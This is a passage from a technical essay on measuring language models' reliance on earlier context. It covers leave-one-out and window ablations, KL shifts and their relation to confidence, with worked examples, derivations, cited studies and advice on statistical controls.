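Suppose the parcel story names its sender twice:

> Ottoline Brandt posted the parcel on a Monday. The clerk had Ms Brandt write the label herself, and when the parcel came back three weeks later, torn and soaked, the sender's name on the label still read Ottoline

Removing either "Brandt" leaves the other for the model to copy, so the probability of "Brandt" at the end might fall only from 0.95 to 0.94. Removing both lowers it to 0.001. Leave-one-out gives a shift of 0.001 nats for each "Brandt", which makes the prediction look as independent of the earlier text as "comb" was, even though removing both produces a shift of 6.36 nats.

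The opposite can happen when a prediction needs two facts together:

> Ilse's coat is in the attic and Jonas's is in the cellar. The keys are in Ilse's coat. To fetch the keys, go to the

Suppose the model gives "attic" a probability of 0.95. Without the second sentence, two places remain plausible, and the probability falls to 0.5. Without the first sentence, or without both, it falls to 0.01. The table compares three ways to reduce these shifts in probability to one number, in nats.

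| | Name once | Name twice | Coats and keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of the single removals | 6.36 | 0.001 | 4.18 |
| Sum of the single removals | 6.36 | 0.002 | 4.67 |
| Removing all of it at once | 6.36 | 6.36 | 4.18 |

The sum counts some of the shift twice in the last column. It also accumulates noise, since removing thirty irrelevant words at 0.02 nats each adds up to 0.6 nats. The maximum avoids that but also misses reliance on the repeated name. Of these measures, only whole-window removal gives the right result in the middle column. Removing pairs of words would also detect that reliance, but thirty words make 435 pairs, and the method would fail if "Brandt" appeared a third time.

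Context length probing grows the window backwards from the target, so it reaches the nearer "Brandt" first and gives it nearly all the credit, while the earlier one gets almost none. The scores always add up to the full shift, because each $\Delta_c$ is a difference between neighboring values of $D_c$ and the intermediate values cancel. The total is therefore trustworthy, but the split between the two copies depends on the order in which the window reaches them. Cífka and Liutkus note that a high score means a token matters given the text after it, and that a token with a low score could still be informative alone.

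*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* treats insensitivity to copies as desirable, arguing that attribution methods should credit uniquely informative text and not duplicates. This is sensible for deciding which documents to keep in a prompt. But it gives the wrong answer for measuring reliance, because the model can depend entirely on a name that appears twice.

Repetition is common enough in ordinary text to affect leave-one-out measurements. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) examined tokens that small and large models both predict well even though similar contexts are rare in the training data. In 61% of these cases, the preceding token had already appeared in the same text followed by the same token, compared with 11.2% in the rest of the corpus. A single earlier copy doesn't cause a problem for leave-one-out, but by the third mention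 of a name there are two, so the model can still use one when the other is removed.

Abbas and colleagues scored the same answers with ten methods and checked how well each score distinguished between answers from memory and answers based on the passages. Removing one passage at a time gave an average AUROC of 0.61, with almost no difference between the maximum and the sum. Two scores that compared the whole sentence with and without all the passages reached 0.67 and 0.70. Comparing the distributions only at the disputed value reached 0.79, probably because averaging over the whole sentence dilutes the one token that matters.

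They suspect that redundancy explains the weak result for single passages, since the model can use another passage or its memory instead. But redundancy may not be the whole explanation. ContextCite, which fits a simple model to the effects of 64 random combinations of removals, should handle repeated passages better, yet it did no better than chance on the one language model they tried. The task also differs from measuring reliance, and even the best score mostly reflected what the model already knew.

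Leftover copies of removed or changed information can spoil an experiment unnoticed. In an early version of their test, Abbas and colleagues changed the dates in the passages but not in the titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might then give the year as 2029, and a model that answered 2016 seemed to be using its memory when it could have taken the date from the title. Depending on the model, the true value was still visible in a title or in the question for between 31% and 95% of the supposed answers from memory. Fixing this roughly halved the measured rates.

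### How many predictions need distant text

Vakilian and colleagues measured how much recent text a model needs to predict the next token. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on passages from six collections, including news articles, government reports and book chapters. For each passage, they lengthened the window of recent text until the model ranked the correct token first, with a margin of at least 0.2 over the runner-up. In 75–80% of cases, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough, even when the full text was as long as 7,000 tokens.

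However, they kept only passages where the model was right and confident with the full text. This makes sense for studying language rather than the models' mistakes, but the figure doesn't cover uncertain predictions, so it can't show whether reliance rises or falls with confidence.

The share also depends on the criterion for enough context. When the researchers instead required a distribution close to the one produced with the full text, short windows were still the most common at a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.2. At 0.1, the window lengths were spread more evenly. Some results became U-shaped, mainly because of the shorter texts, with many predictions needing either very little of the text or nearly all of it.

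This helps explain why other studies seem to find the opposite. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) doubled the available context on six books, starting from lengths between 2,000 and 32,000 tokens. Each doubling raised the probability of 40–55% of the tokens and lowered it for 35–46%, so distant text changes most predictions a little. The net gain was small. For one model, the average surprise per token fell from 2.105 to 2.015 as the context grew from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens.

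*Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) also finds that uncertainty keeps falling over the whole range of context lengths it covers. Both results are compatible with short-context dominance, because more context can keep improving a prediction slightly long after the right word has become the most likely one.

Names are the main exception. Cífka and Liutkus found that most of the improvement in GPT-2 and GPT-J came from windows of 8 to 256 tokens. Proper nouns were the hardest words to predict from short contexts, but predictions kept improving as the window grew, and proper nouns became easier to predict than common nouns once it reached 162 tokens. Hu and colleagues saw the largest gains for nouns and adjectives, and usually for the first token of a word, as one would expect when the rest of the word can be predicted from its beginning.

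They also noticed that the top probability tended to rise with more context even when the top token was wrong, so adding context can raise confidence without improving the prediction.

How much a token relies on distant text depends partly on the model. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) defines a token's dependency length as the shortest context that recovers 90% of the full-context performance, and finds that models learn tokens with long dependencies later in training. A less trained model might therefore show smaller shifts on the same document because it hasn't yet learned to use the distant text.

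The main consequence for a correlation study is that KL shifts are heavily skewed. Suppose 970 of 1,000 targets have a shift of 0.01 nats and 30 have a shift of 5. The mean is 0.16 nats, sixteen times the median, and the 30 large shifts make up 94% of the total. If a second sample of 1,000 had 20 large shifts, its mean would be 0.11 nats, and with 40 it would be 0.21. It is better to report the median and several percentiles, plot the shifts on a log scale and use rank correlations alongside Pearson's.

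A study should keep the largest shifts rather than discard them as outliers, because they come from the predictions that really depend on distant text. If a random sample contains too few of these, the study can add extra names as targets, but it should report them separately because they would distort any estimate for ordinary text. Choosing targets by their confidence would distort the correlation between confidence and reliance.

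### When one small word changes the answer

Short-context dominance concerns typical predictions, but in particular cases, removing a single trivial-looking word can reverse a model's answer. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (October 2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues studied CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. They asked GPT-5.2 each question 100 times, then removed one token at a time and asked another 100 times for each removal.

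On one question, the model was right every time, but removing "hard" from "hard-working" lowered its accuracy to about 0%. On a nearly identical question with different variable names, its accuracy was 8.0%, and removing any of several tokens raised it to nearly 100%.

Removing text that the questions logically require had little effect. When Clarke and colleagues removed the background conditions and the description of what causes what, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Without the probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. They conclude that the models rely on superficial patterns, probably learned from earlier CLadder data.

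The "hard-working" case shows that nobody can safely decide in advance which words are too trivial to ablate. It is weaker evidence about reliance in general, because it is an extreme example from a handful of displayed questions and doesn't give a rate. Removing "hard" also leaves the fragment "-working", so the model may have reacted to the damaged word instead of the missing meaning. Clarke and colleagues also had the model generate a new answer each time and counted correct answers. A teacher-forced KL shift measures something narrower, and it can be small even when an answer flips if the two options were already nearly tied.

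### What a small study costs, and which controls it needs

A study with 50 documents, 20 targets per document and 30 removals per target needs 30,000 ablated passes, plus one pass per document for the full distributions. If each pass covers 1,000 tokens, the model processes about 30 million tokens. At a tenth of a second per pass, this takes about 50 minutes.

If all 20 targets come after the same 30 words, each removal can be used for all of them, and the total falls to 1,500 passes. The program can also reuse the cache for everything before the removed word, because that part of the cache doesn't depend on it. It must recompute everything after the word, for the reason that *KV-Repurpose* illustrates.

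Removing the whole window takes one pass per target, or 1,000 in all, and each pass covers only the last few dozen tokens. Vakilian and colleagues found that such a check added 35 to 67 milliseconds, about 6–8% of the running time for a 6,000-token text. It therefore makes sense to run this check first and remove individual words only for targets where the window made a difference.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) gives a method for estimating every leave-one-out value. The number of model calls it needs depends on the acceptable error, not on the number of units. This could make leave-one-out measurement practical for long documents, but even an accurate estimate would not account for the second "Brandt".

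Some of the saved time should go to controls:

- Run the unchanged text twice. Any shift between the two runs is numerical noise, and smaller shifts in the study mean nothing.
- For each removal, also remove irrelevant text of the same length, at a similar distance and with the same kind of words. This shows how much of the shift comes from damaging the text at all. It doubles the 30,000 passes to 60,000.
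- When replacing words, include some ordinary swaps. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) compares texts introduced as "the hospital's record" and "the school's record", with 32 such word pairs, to see how far any one-word change moves the predictions. It takes the median over positions, so a few large shifts can't dominate.
- Plant a fact whose effect is known. Vakilian and colleagues wrote questions with the answer either inside the last 32 tokens or further back. The distances between the short-window and full distributions were mostly below 0.4 in the first group and above 0.7 in the second.
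- Search what remains for other copies of the removed information, including titles, headings and the question.
- Repeat a sample of the removals with a second operator. If masking and deletion rank the targets differently, the result depends on the method of removal.

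## What confidence can and cannot imply about the KL shift

The formula for the KL shift includes the entropy of the full distribution, which confidence scores also reflect. Some correlation between the shift and confidence can therefore come from the arithmetic alone, regardless of how the model uses context. The amount depends on the ablated distribution.

### Entropy is one term of the shift

Splitting the logarithm in the definition of KL divergence gives

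$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log p_i - \sum_i p_i \log q_i = -H(p) - \sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

The last part, including its minus sign, is the cross-entropy, $C(p,q)$. It is the average surprise, $-\log q_i$, of someone who expects $q$ when the tokens come from $p$. The entropy is the average surprise of someone who expects $p$. *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* splits the divergence in the same way.

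Negative entropy is a common confidence score, and here it is again as a term of the shift. If the cross-entropy stayed put while the entropy varied from token to token, confidence and the shift would rise together exactly. But the cross-entropy also depends on $p$, and it usually moves too. The covariance between negative entropy and the shift, taken over many positions, works out as

$$\mathrm{Cov}(-H,\; C - H) = \mathrm{Var}(H) - \mathrm{Cov}(H, C)$$

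This is positive when, on a straight-line fit, the cross-entropy rises by less than one nat for each extra nat of entropy, and negative when it rises by more.

If entropy and cross-entropy were uncorrelated and equally variable, negative entropy would have a correlation of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, with the shift. A researcher might take that for a strong finding about how models use context, but it follows from the shift being equal to cross-entropy minus entropy.

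### When the ablated run is uniform

The arithmetic has its strongest effect when the ablation leaves the model with no idea what comes next. If $q$ gives each of $V$ tokens a probability of $1/V$, then $-\log q_i$ is $\log V$ for every token, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \log V - H(p)$$

If the prediction without the earlier context were uniform, the KL shift would equal $\log V$ minus the entropy of the original prediction. *Learning for Single-Shot Confidence Calibration in Deep Neural Networks through Stochastic Inferences* (2018) uses this relation for image classifiers and similar networks, where pulling a prediction towards uniform is the same as raising its entropy. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, $\log V$ is 11.93 nats, so a prediction with an entropy of 0.17 nats would have a shift of 11.76 nats, and one with an entropy of 3 nats would have a shift of 8.93. The correlation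 between negative entropy and the shift would be exactly 1, and the shift could be calculated without running the ablation.

In practice, ablating context seldom leaves a model close to uniform guessing. Shim (2025), in *Measuring and Analyzing Intelligence via Contextual Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, measured next-token entropy on the openings of three books, using context windows of 3 to 600 tokens. Uniform guessing over Llama 3.3's vocabulary would have an entropy of about 17 bits. With 30 tokens of context, the model's average entropy was between 1.4 and 3.2 bits, depending on the book. An ablation that keeps the last 32 tokens therefore leaves a fairly sharp distribution.

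With only three tokens left, Llama 3.3 averaged 11.2 to 11.6 bits and Qwen 2.5 averaged 6.3 to 6.4. A very severe ablation would bring Llama closer to the uniform case than it would bring Qwen, so the two families could show different correlations for arithmetic reasons alone.

Whole answers seem to behave similarly. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026), accuracy on one subset of questions fell to 0.05 as the researchers removed context, but confidence in the answers was still 0.52. Models that lose the relevant text often favor a particular wrong answer.

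### When the ablated run is an average over contexts

A more realistic baseline is a model that doesn't know what the missing text was but knows what it might have been. Its best prediction is the average of the full distributions over all the possible contexts, weighted by how likely each one is. When $q$ is that average, the mean cross-entropy is just $H(q)$, because averaging $p_i$ over contexts gives $q_i$. So

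$$\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)] = H(q) - \mathbb{E}\,[H(p)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over contexts. The right-hand side is the mutual information between the context and the next token, which is the average amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Shim proves this for language models, taking the next token to be one drawn from the model's own distribution, which need not be the word in the book.

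For Llama 3.3 on *Ulysses*, with 600 tokens of context, the averaged distribution had an entropy of 8.15 bits, and the individual predictions had a mean entropy of 0.22 bits. The mutual information was therefore 7.94 bits, or 5.50 nats. Qwen 2.5 was less confident, with a mean prediction entropy of 3.70 bits, and its mutual information was lower, at 5.57 bits. The more confident model therefore had the larger mean shift, which is expected from the formula when the averaged distributions have similar entropies.

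But this relation concerns averages, and it can reverse across individual predictions. Suppose a café prints order slips that end with the name of a drink. On nine slips out of ten, the earlier text makes "tea" certain. On the tenth, it leaves "cocoa" and "cider" equally likely. Without the earlier text, an ideal model would give "tea" a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each. The shift is then only 0.105 nats on each tea slip, because "tea" was already likely, and 2.303 nats on the tenth. The mean shift is 0.325 nats, which equals $H(q)$, 0.394, minus the mean entropy, 0.069, as the identity requires. Yet the uncertain prediction has the larger shift, so the correlation between confidence and the shift across the ten slips is −1.

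The size of the mean shift also depends on which text the baseline leaves out. Shim's baseline is roughly a reader who doesn't know where in the book the next word comes from, so the shift includes the effect of the nearest words as well as the distant ones. On *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Llama 3.3 averaged 0.17 bits of entropy with 90 tokens and 0.12 bits with 600. Shim takes such low figures as a sign that the model had memorized the book. Whatever the cause, the model was already nearly certain of most words with 90 tokens, so earlier text could add very little.

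A real model given shortened text won't produce exactly the ideal average. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, derive the effect of this for a limited window. Applied to an ablation, with $\bar p$ for the ideal average and $q$ for what the model actually predicts, their result becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)] = \mathbb{E}\,[H(\bar p) - H(p)] + \mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, q)]$$

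The first term on the right is the information in the missing text, and the second is the model's error when predicting without that text. Deleting words can increase the second term if it leaves broken grammar, even if the words contained nothing useful.

For ordinary long documents, the first term is probably about one nat. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, scored four Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5 base models on old books and scientific papers. Average entropy fell by 1.3 to 1.5 bits per token, or 0.9 to 1.0 nats, as the context grew from 16 tokens to about 100 kilobytes. The models' average surprisal exceeded their entropy by at most 4% at any context length, so the drop wasn't simply due to growing overconfidence. But Lufkin and colleagues warn that such a drop may not equal the true mutual information in the text, and that matching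 averages don't prove the probabilities are right.

They also found that average surprise differed between passages many times as much as context changed it within any one passage. This weakens the case for the shortcut. If most differences in certainty come from how predictable a passage is regardless of the distant text, low entropy mostly indicates an easy passage and only slightly reflects the distant text's effect.

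The same quantity exists for a single token. *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies the log-probability change, $\log p(x) - \log q(x)$, as the conditional pointwise mutual information between the token and the distant text, given the recent text. The paper uses it to decide which parts of a document a model should train on while reading. Ignoring the sign worked 3 to 5% better than setting negative values to zero, which is another reason to keep them.

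### Four small cases

Confidence only loosely constrains the KL shift, as a multiple-choice quiz can show. The vocabulary consists of the letters A to D, and the ablation removes a passage before the question.

| | Full distribution $p$ | Ablated distribution $q$ | Top probability | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The passage supplies the answer | .97, .01, .01, .01 | .25, .25, .25, .25 | 0.97 | 1.22 | 2.08 | 0.32 |
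| 2. The model knew it already | .97, .01, .01, .01 | .96, .02, .01, .01 | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 3. The passage reverses a guess | .49, .49, .01, .01 | .01, .01, .49, .49 | 0.49 | 3.74 | 3.74 | 0.60 |
| 4. The passage is no help | .25, .25, .25, .25 | .25, .25, .25, .25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In case 1, the uniform formula gives a KL divergence of $\log 4 - H(p)$, or 1.386 − 0.168 = 1.22 nats. In case 2, only the first two tokens' probabilities change, so the KL is $0.97 \log(0.97/0.96) + 0.01 \log(0.01/0.02)$, or 0.0101 − 0.0069 = 0.003 nats. In case 3, the ratio $p_i/q_i$ is 49 for two tokens and 1/49 for the other two, so the KL is $(0.98 - 0.02)\log 49 = 3.74$ nats.

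Cases 1 and 2 repeat the contrast between "Brandt" and "comb", but their full distributions are identical, so no token confidence score can distinguish them. Case 3 has the largest shift, although the model's prediction is uncertain. The entropy is 0.79 nats both with and without the passage, so comparing the two entropies wouldn't show that the passage had reversed the prediction.

Across the four cases, the correlation between top probability and the KL shift is about −0.16. Without case 3, it is +0.50. Spearman's rank correlation for all four is +0.32, and using negative entropy as the confidence score gives a Pearson correlation of −0.01. The four cases are invented, so these numbers don't estimate the correlation in real text. The correlation can be positive or negative depending on the mix of cases in the sample, so only measurements on real text can show which sign it has there.

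### When ablation changes the top token

Confidence has one definite implication for the KL shift, but drawing it requires an extra fact from the ablated run. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) tested whether the documents a model cites influence its answers. Their software didn't provide token probabilities, so they removed one document at a time, had the model answer again, and scored how much the wording and citations changed. They proved that, under certain conditions, a change in the wording implies a minimum KL shift.

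The proposition concerns greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the top token. Suppose the top token $w$ has a probability of at least $1 - \varepsilon$ in the full run, where $\varepsilon$ is less than one half, and a different token is on top after the ablation. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \ge 2\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \varepsilon\right)^2$$

The proof has three steps:

1. In the ablated run, some other token is at least as likely as $w$. The two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so $q(w)$ is at most one half.
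2. The probability of $w$ therefore differs between the runs by at least $(1 - \varepsilon) - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2} - \varepsilon$. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that $p$ and $q$ give to any set of tokens, must be at least this big.
3. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, states that the KL divergence is at least twice the square of the total variation distance.

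As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the bound approaches half a nat. Faizan and Alharthi assume high confidence at every step before the two answers diverge, but the proof needs high confidence at the step of divergence itself.

The bound can be made tighter by sorting the tokens into two groups, $w$ and everything else. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) uses a two-outcome KL divergence of this kind to compare how often models write a feminine pronoun with and without context. Merging tokens can never increase the KL divergence, because it only discards differences within a group. With $a = p(w)$ and $b = q(w)$, this gives

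$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \ge a \log\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

A changed top token still means that $b$ is at most one half. When $a$ is above one half, the right-hand side is smallest at $b = \tfrac{1}{2}$, where it equals $\log 2 - h(a)$. Here $h(a) = -a\log a - (1-a)\log(1-a)$ is the binary entropy, the entropy of a two-way choice. It is the same for $a$ and $1 - a$, and it shrinks as $a$ moves from one half towards 1, so

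$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \ge \log 2 - h(\varepsilon)$$

| Top probability in the full run | Bound from Pinsker's inequality, nats | Bound from grouping, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.80 | 0.180 | 0.193 |
| 0.90 | 0.320 | 0.368 |
| 0.95 | 0.405 | 0.495 |
| 0.99 | 0.480 | 0.637 |

No better bound is possible from these two facts alone. If only two tokens have any probability and the ablation makes them equally likely, the shift is exactly $\log 2 - h(\varepsilon)$, and moving even slightly more probability to the originally less likely token makes it the top prediction.

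So the more confident a prediction is, the larger the minimum shift needed for an ablation to overturn it. "Comb" had a probability of 0.95, which puts the minimum at 0.495 nats. Its shift was only 0.003 nats, so the ablation can't have changed the top token. "Brandt" had a shift of 6.36 nats, far above the minimum.

A large shift doesn't imply a changed top token, though. In Faizan and Alharthi's counterexample, two tokens go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4. The first stays on top, but the shift is 0.226 nats. They print 0.092, which is an arithmetic error. With a real vocabulary, the shift can be far larger. A surname might fall from 0.95 to 0.02 and still be the most likely of many names. If we lump the other tokens together, that is a shift of 3.5 nats with no visible change in the output.

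The proposition supports their scoring method less than they suggest. Greedy decoding picks the same token every time even if the top two have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and at 0.51 the bound is only 0.0002 nats. Two long answers may well first diverge at such a point, where the model could have phrased something either way. In their one worked example, the change score averaged 0.97 out of 1 over ten removals, so almost all the wording changed almost every time. These changes probably include a good deal of rephrasing. Without the token probabilities, there is no way to tell which changes began at a confident prediction.

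The same difficulty limits the result's use as a shortcut, because applying the bound requires knowing that the top token changed, which can only be found out with an ablation.

### Sharper logits

Confidence and the KL shift can also rise together because of a change unrelated to which words the model draws on. The simplest example is temperature scaling, which *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) describes as multiplying all the logits by one positive number. Entropy neurons have a similar effect.

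Suppose a full run gives three tokens logits of 2, 1 and 0. One possible ablation swaps the top two tokens, giving 1, 2 and 0. Another only narrows the lead, giving 1.5, 1 and 0. In the table, the logits of the full and ablated runs are multiplied by the same factor.

| Factor | Top probability, full run | KL shift if the top two swap | KL shift if the lead narrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.008 |
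| 1 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 1.50 | 0.073 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 3.85 | 0.074 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 7.99 | 0.016 |

As the factor increases from 0.5 to 2, confidence and both shifts rise together. The missing words have the same relative effect on the logits at every factor, and the ranking of tokens within each run doesn't change. If predictions in a sample differ in sharpness in this way, confidence will be positively correlated with the shifts across them.

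*Ambient LLMs* (2026) gives a general ceiling on the KL divergence between the distributions produced by two sets of logits at temperature $T$. The ceiling is $\Delta^2/(8T^2)$, where $\Delta$ is the range of the differences between the two sets. In the swap, the differences are 1, −1 and 0, so $\Delta$ is 2 and the ceiling at $T = 1$ is 0.5 nats, just above the actual divergence of 0.42 nats. Doubling the logits has the same effect as halving the temperature, so it makes the ceiling four times as high.

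The shift doesn't have to rise with its ceiling. In the last column, it falls again at a factor of 8. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) notes that a temperature near zero collapses a distribution onto a single point. Extreme sharpening therefore brings the shift close to zero when both runs have the same top token, because they collapse onto the same point, and makes it very large when the ablation changed the top token.

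Rank correlations can be affected too. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) found that, in small networks that don't process language, rescaling the logits changes how examples rank by confidence. Two of the earlier sentences show the same effect. "Sofa" had a top probability of 0.48, with "couch" close behind, and the leading raffle number had 0.12, with 88 others at 0.01 each. Multiplying the logits by 3 raises "sofa" only to 0.52, because "couch" remains almost as likely, but it raises the leading raffle number to 0.95, so the raffle prediction is now the more confident one.

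Comparing models by their average KL shift, or by the correlation between KL shift and confidence, is therefore risky when one model has sharper logits than the other.

### Checks on a correlation

The first check is to compute the reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), which contains the entropy of $q$ instead of the entropy of $p$. This removes the shared term, but the full distribution $p$ still affects the result through $\log p_i$. As $p$ gets sharper, tokens with low probability under $p$ add more to the total. In the swap example, the reverse divergence doesn't help because both directions give the same values.

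Jensen-Shannon divergence limits the damage from extreme values. With $m$ for the midpoint of the two distributions, it equals

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = H(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(q)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) still includes the entropy of $p$, at half weight, but its upper bound of 0.69 nats matters more. At a factor of 8, the swap has a KL shift of 7.99 nats and a JSD of 0.69. If a correlation appears with KL divergence and disappears with JSD, a few very large shifts probably cause it.

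A partial correlation takes a third variable into account. With $c$ for confidence, $d$ for the shift and $g$ for the entropy of the ablated run, it is

$$r_{cd \cdot g} = \frac{r_{cd} - r_{cg}\,r_{dg}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{cg}^2)(1 - r_{dg}^2)}}$$

Words like "comb" have high confidence but tiny KL shifts, which lowers the ordinary correlation between the two. Controlling for the ablated entropy means comparing "Brandt" mainly with other words that were hard to guess without the distant text. It also removes part of the effect of sharper logits, because sharper logits usually lower the entropy of both runs.

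However, controlling for the ablated run's entropy, $H(q)$, strengthens the arithmetic link between confidence and the KL shift. For an ideal ablated run, the mean shift is $H(q) - \mathbb{E}[H(p)]$, so when $H(q)$ is held constant, the mean shift must rise as the mean entropy of the full run falls. A high partial correlation is therefore expected. It doesn't show that confidence could replace the ablation, because calculating the partial correlation requires the ablated run. The partial correlation is most useful alongside the ordinary correlation. A large gap between the two suggests that differences in how predictable the words were from nearby text had hidden the link.

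Two more checks take almost no extra compute while both sets of logits are in memory. One is to multiply all the logits by 0.5 and by 2 and recompute the correlation, which shows how much it depends on sharpness. The other is to record whether the ablation changed the top token. Rescaling the logits doesn't change which token ranks first, so this measure doesn't depend on sharpness, but it misses every shift that leaves the top token unchanged.

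## Correlating the two and comparing model families

Suppose a study measures confidence and KL shift for 20 target tokens in each of 50 documents, giving 1,000 pairs of numbers. Skewed shifts, the mix of words and the grouping of tokens into documents can all distort the correlation between the two measures.

### Computing the correlation

The first step is a scatter plot with the shifts on a log scale. Top probabilities cluster near 1, so it helps to plot negative entropy or the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead. If the plot shows words like "Brandt" in one group and words like "comb" in another, a single correlation coefficient won't describe the data well.

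Pearson's correlation can be small even when confidence and reliance are clearly related. In the invented sample from earlier, with 970 shifts of 0.01 nats and 30 of 5 nats, it would be only about 0.17 even if the 30 tokens with large shifts were on average a full standard deviation more confident than the rest. It would be this small because so few tokens have large shifts. In real data, a few extreme shifts can also dominate the correlation, so it helps to take the log of the shifts first.

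Spearman's correlation has the opposite weakness because it counts every rank equally. In a sample like this, it mostly reflects the order of the 970 tokens whose shifts are close to zero, where numerical noise matters most. That noise also depends on confidence. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) compares the log-probabilities from two inference engines, the programs that run a model. On two prompts, the standard deviation of the difference was about $0.09(1-p)$ for a token with probability $p$, which is 0.045 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.0045 at 0.95. If the full and ablated runs used different engines, low-confidence tokens would tend to show larger shifts even with no text removed, which would lower Spearman's correlation. Both runs should use the same engine, and shifts below the noise level should count as ties.

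It also helps to report how often the shift exceeds a fixed size, such as 0.5 nats, at each confidence level, because this shows directly whether confident tokens are more likely to depend on the distant text.

Some features of a token affect both its confidence and its shift. A token late in a document has more text before it, so the model tends to be more confident, and an ablation that keeps only the last 32 tokens removes more. Confidence and shift then both rise with position, so they can correlate even if they are unrelated among tokens at the same position. Part of speech and frequency matter too, since Hu and colleagues found that frequent tokens gain least from distant text. To control for these features, a researcher can convert confidence and shift to ranks, use a regression to predict each from position, part of speech and frequency, and correlate the two sets of prediction errors.

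Reporting repeated and new phrases separately is better than adjusting for repetition. Copying an earlier phrase is a form of context reliance, so adjusting for it would remove part of the effect under study.

Tokens from the same document share a topic, a style and a cast of names, so 1,000 tokens from 50 documents carry less information than 1,000 tokens from 1,000 documents. A bootstrap over documents takes this into account:

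1. Draw 50 documents at random from the 50, allowing repeats, and keep all the tokens of each one drawn.
2. Compute the correlation on this new sample.
3. Repeat 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

Another option is to compute a correlation within each document and pool the results. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) does this for a number describing the shape of the sorted logits, which it correlates with entropy and other statistics in four models on ten books each. It converts each of the 40 correlations with Fisher's transformation,

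$$z = \operatorname{artanh}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which has a variance of roughly $1/(N-3)$ for $N$ independent pairs, and takes a weighted average that allows the true correlation to differ between books and models. It also reports $I^2$, the share of the variation among the 40 results that goes beyond chance. If $N$ counts neighboring tokens as independent, the formula understates the chance variation and so makes $I^2$ too high. Allowing for real differences between books repairs some of this, but a bootstrap over books would be safer.

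### The nearest measurements

No published study seems to have correlated token confidence with the KL shift from removing earlier text in ordinary left-to-right models from several families. The evidence comes from experiments that differ from this test in at least one important way.

Vegeto (2026) used the closest design in *Right Reset*, a method for splitting documents into chunks. Vegeto removed everything before a possible cut, had the model reread the next 24 tokens, and averaged the KL shift over them. The six models included versions of Qwen, Gemma, GPT-2 and Pythia, and the texts came from ten books and technical guides. A good cut is one with a small shift. Vegeto's method finds good cuts by comparing the model's internal states with and without the earlier text. In Pythia-410M, the mean shift at its cuts was 0.331 nats lower than at the places left uncut. For cuts chosen by surprisal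 (how improbable the model found the words that actually followed), it was only 0.082 nats lower. In the other five models, surprisal did no better than a score based on attention.

The surprisal method tended to cut before surprising text, so the Pythia result hints that shifts are larger where the text is more predictable. But surprisal depends on which word the author wrote, and Vegeto reports no correlation between confidence and the shift.

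*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) plots entropy against the influence of prompt words in eight models. However, that entropy measures how uncertain the model would be about the prompt word itself, not how confident it is in its output.

In *Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahin, Saikia and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation between confidence and a KL shift in two masked diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, on four sets of math and programming problems. These models start with a row of blanks and fill in several at a time, in any order, so researchers can reveal one token and see how the predictions for the other blanks change. At five stages of each answer, they revealed the token the model was most confident about, ran the model again, and measured the KL divergence between the old and new predictions at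 the seven next most confident blanks. They computed Spearman's correlation between confidence and the shift over those seven blanks, then averaged it over 500 such cases for each model and problem set.

The eight averages ranged from −0.114 to 0.116, and four of them were negative. Attention from a blank to the revealed position correlated more strongly with the shift, with averages from 0.20 to 0.44.

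The study's design may partly explain the weak result for confidence. All seven blanks were among the eight where the model was most confident, and a narrow range of confidence tends to shrink any correlation. Sahin and colleagues also measured confidence before revealing the new token. In an ablation study, that corresponds to confidence in the ablated run, whereas the shortcut would use confidence in the full run.

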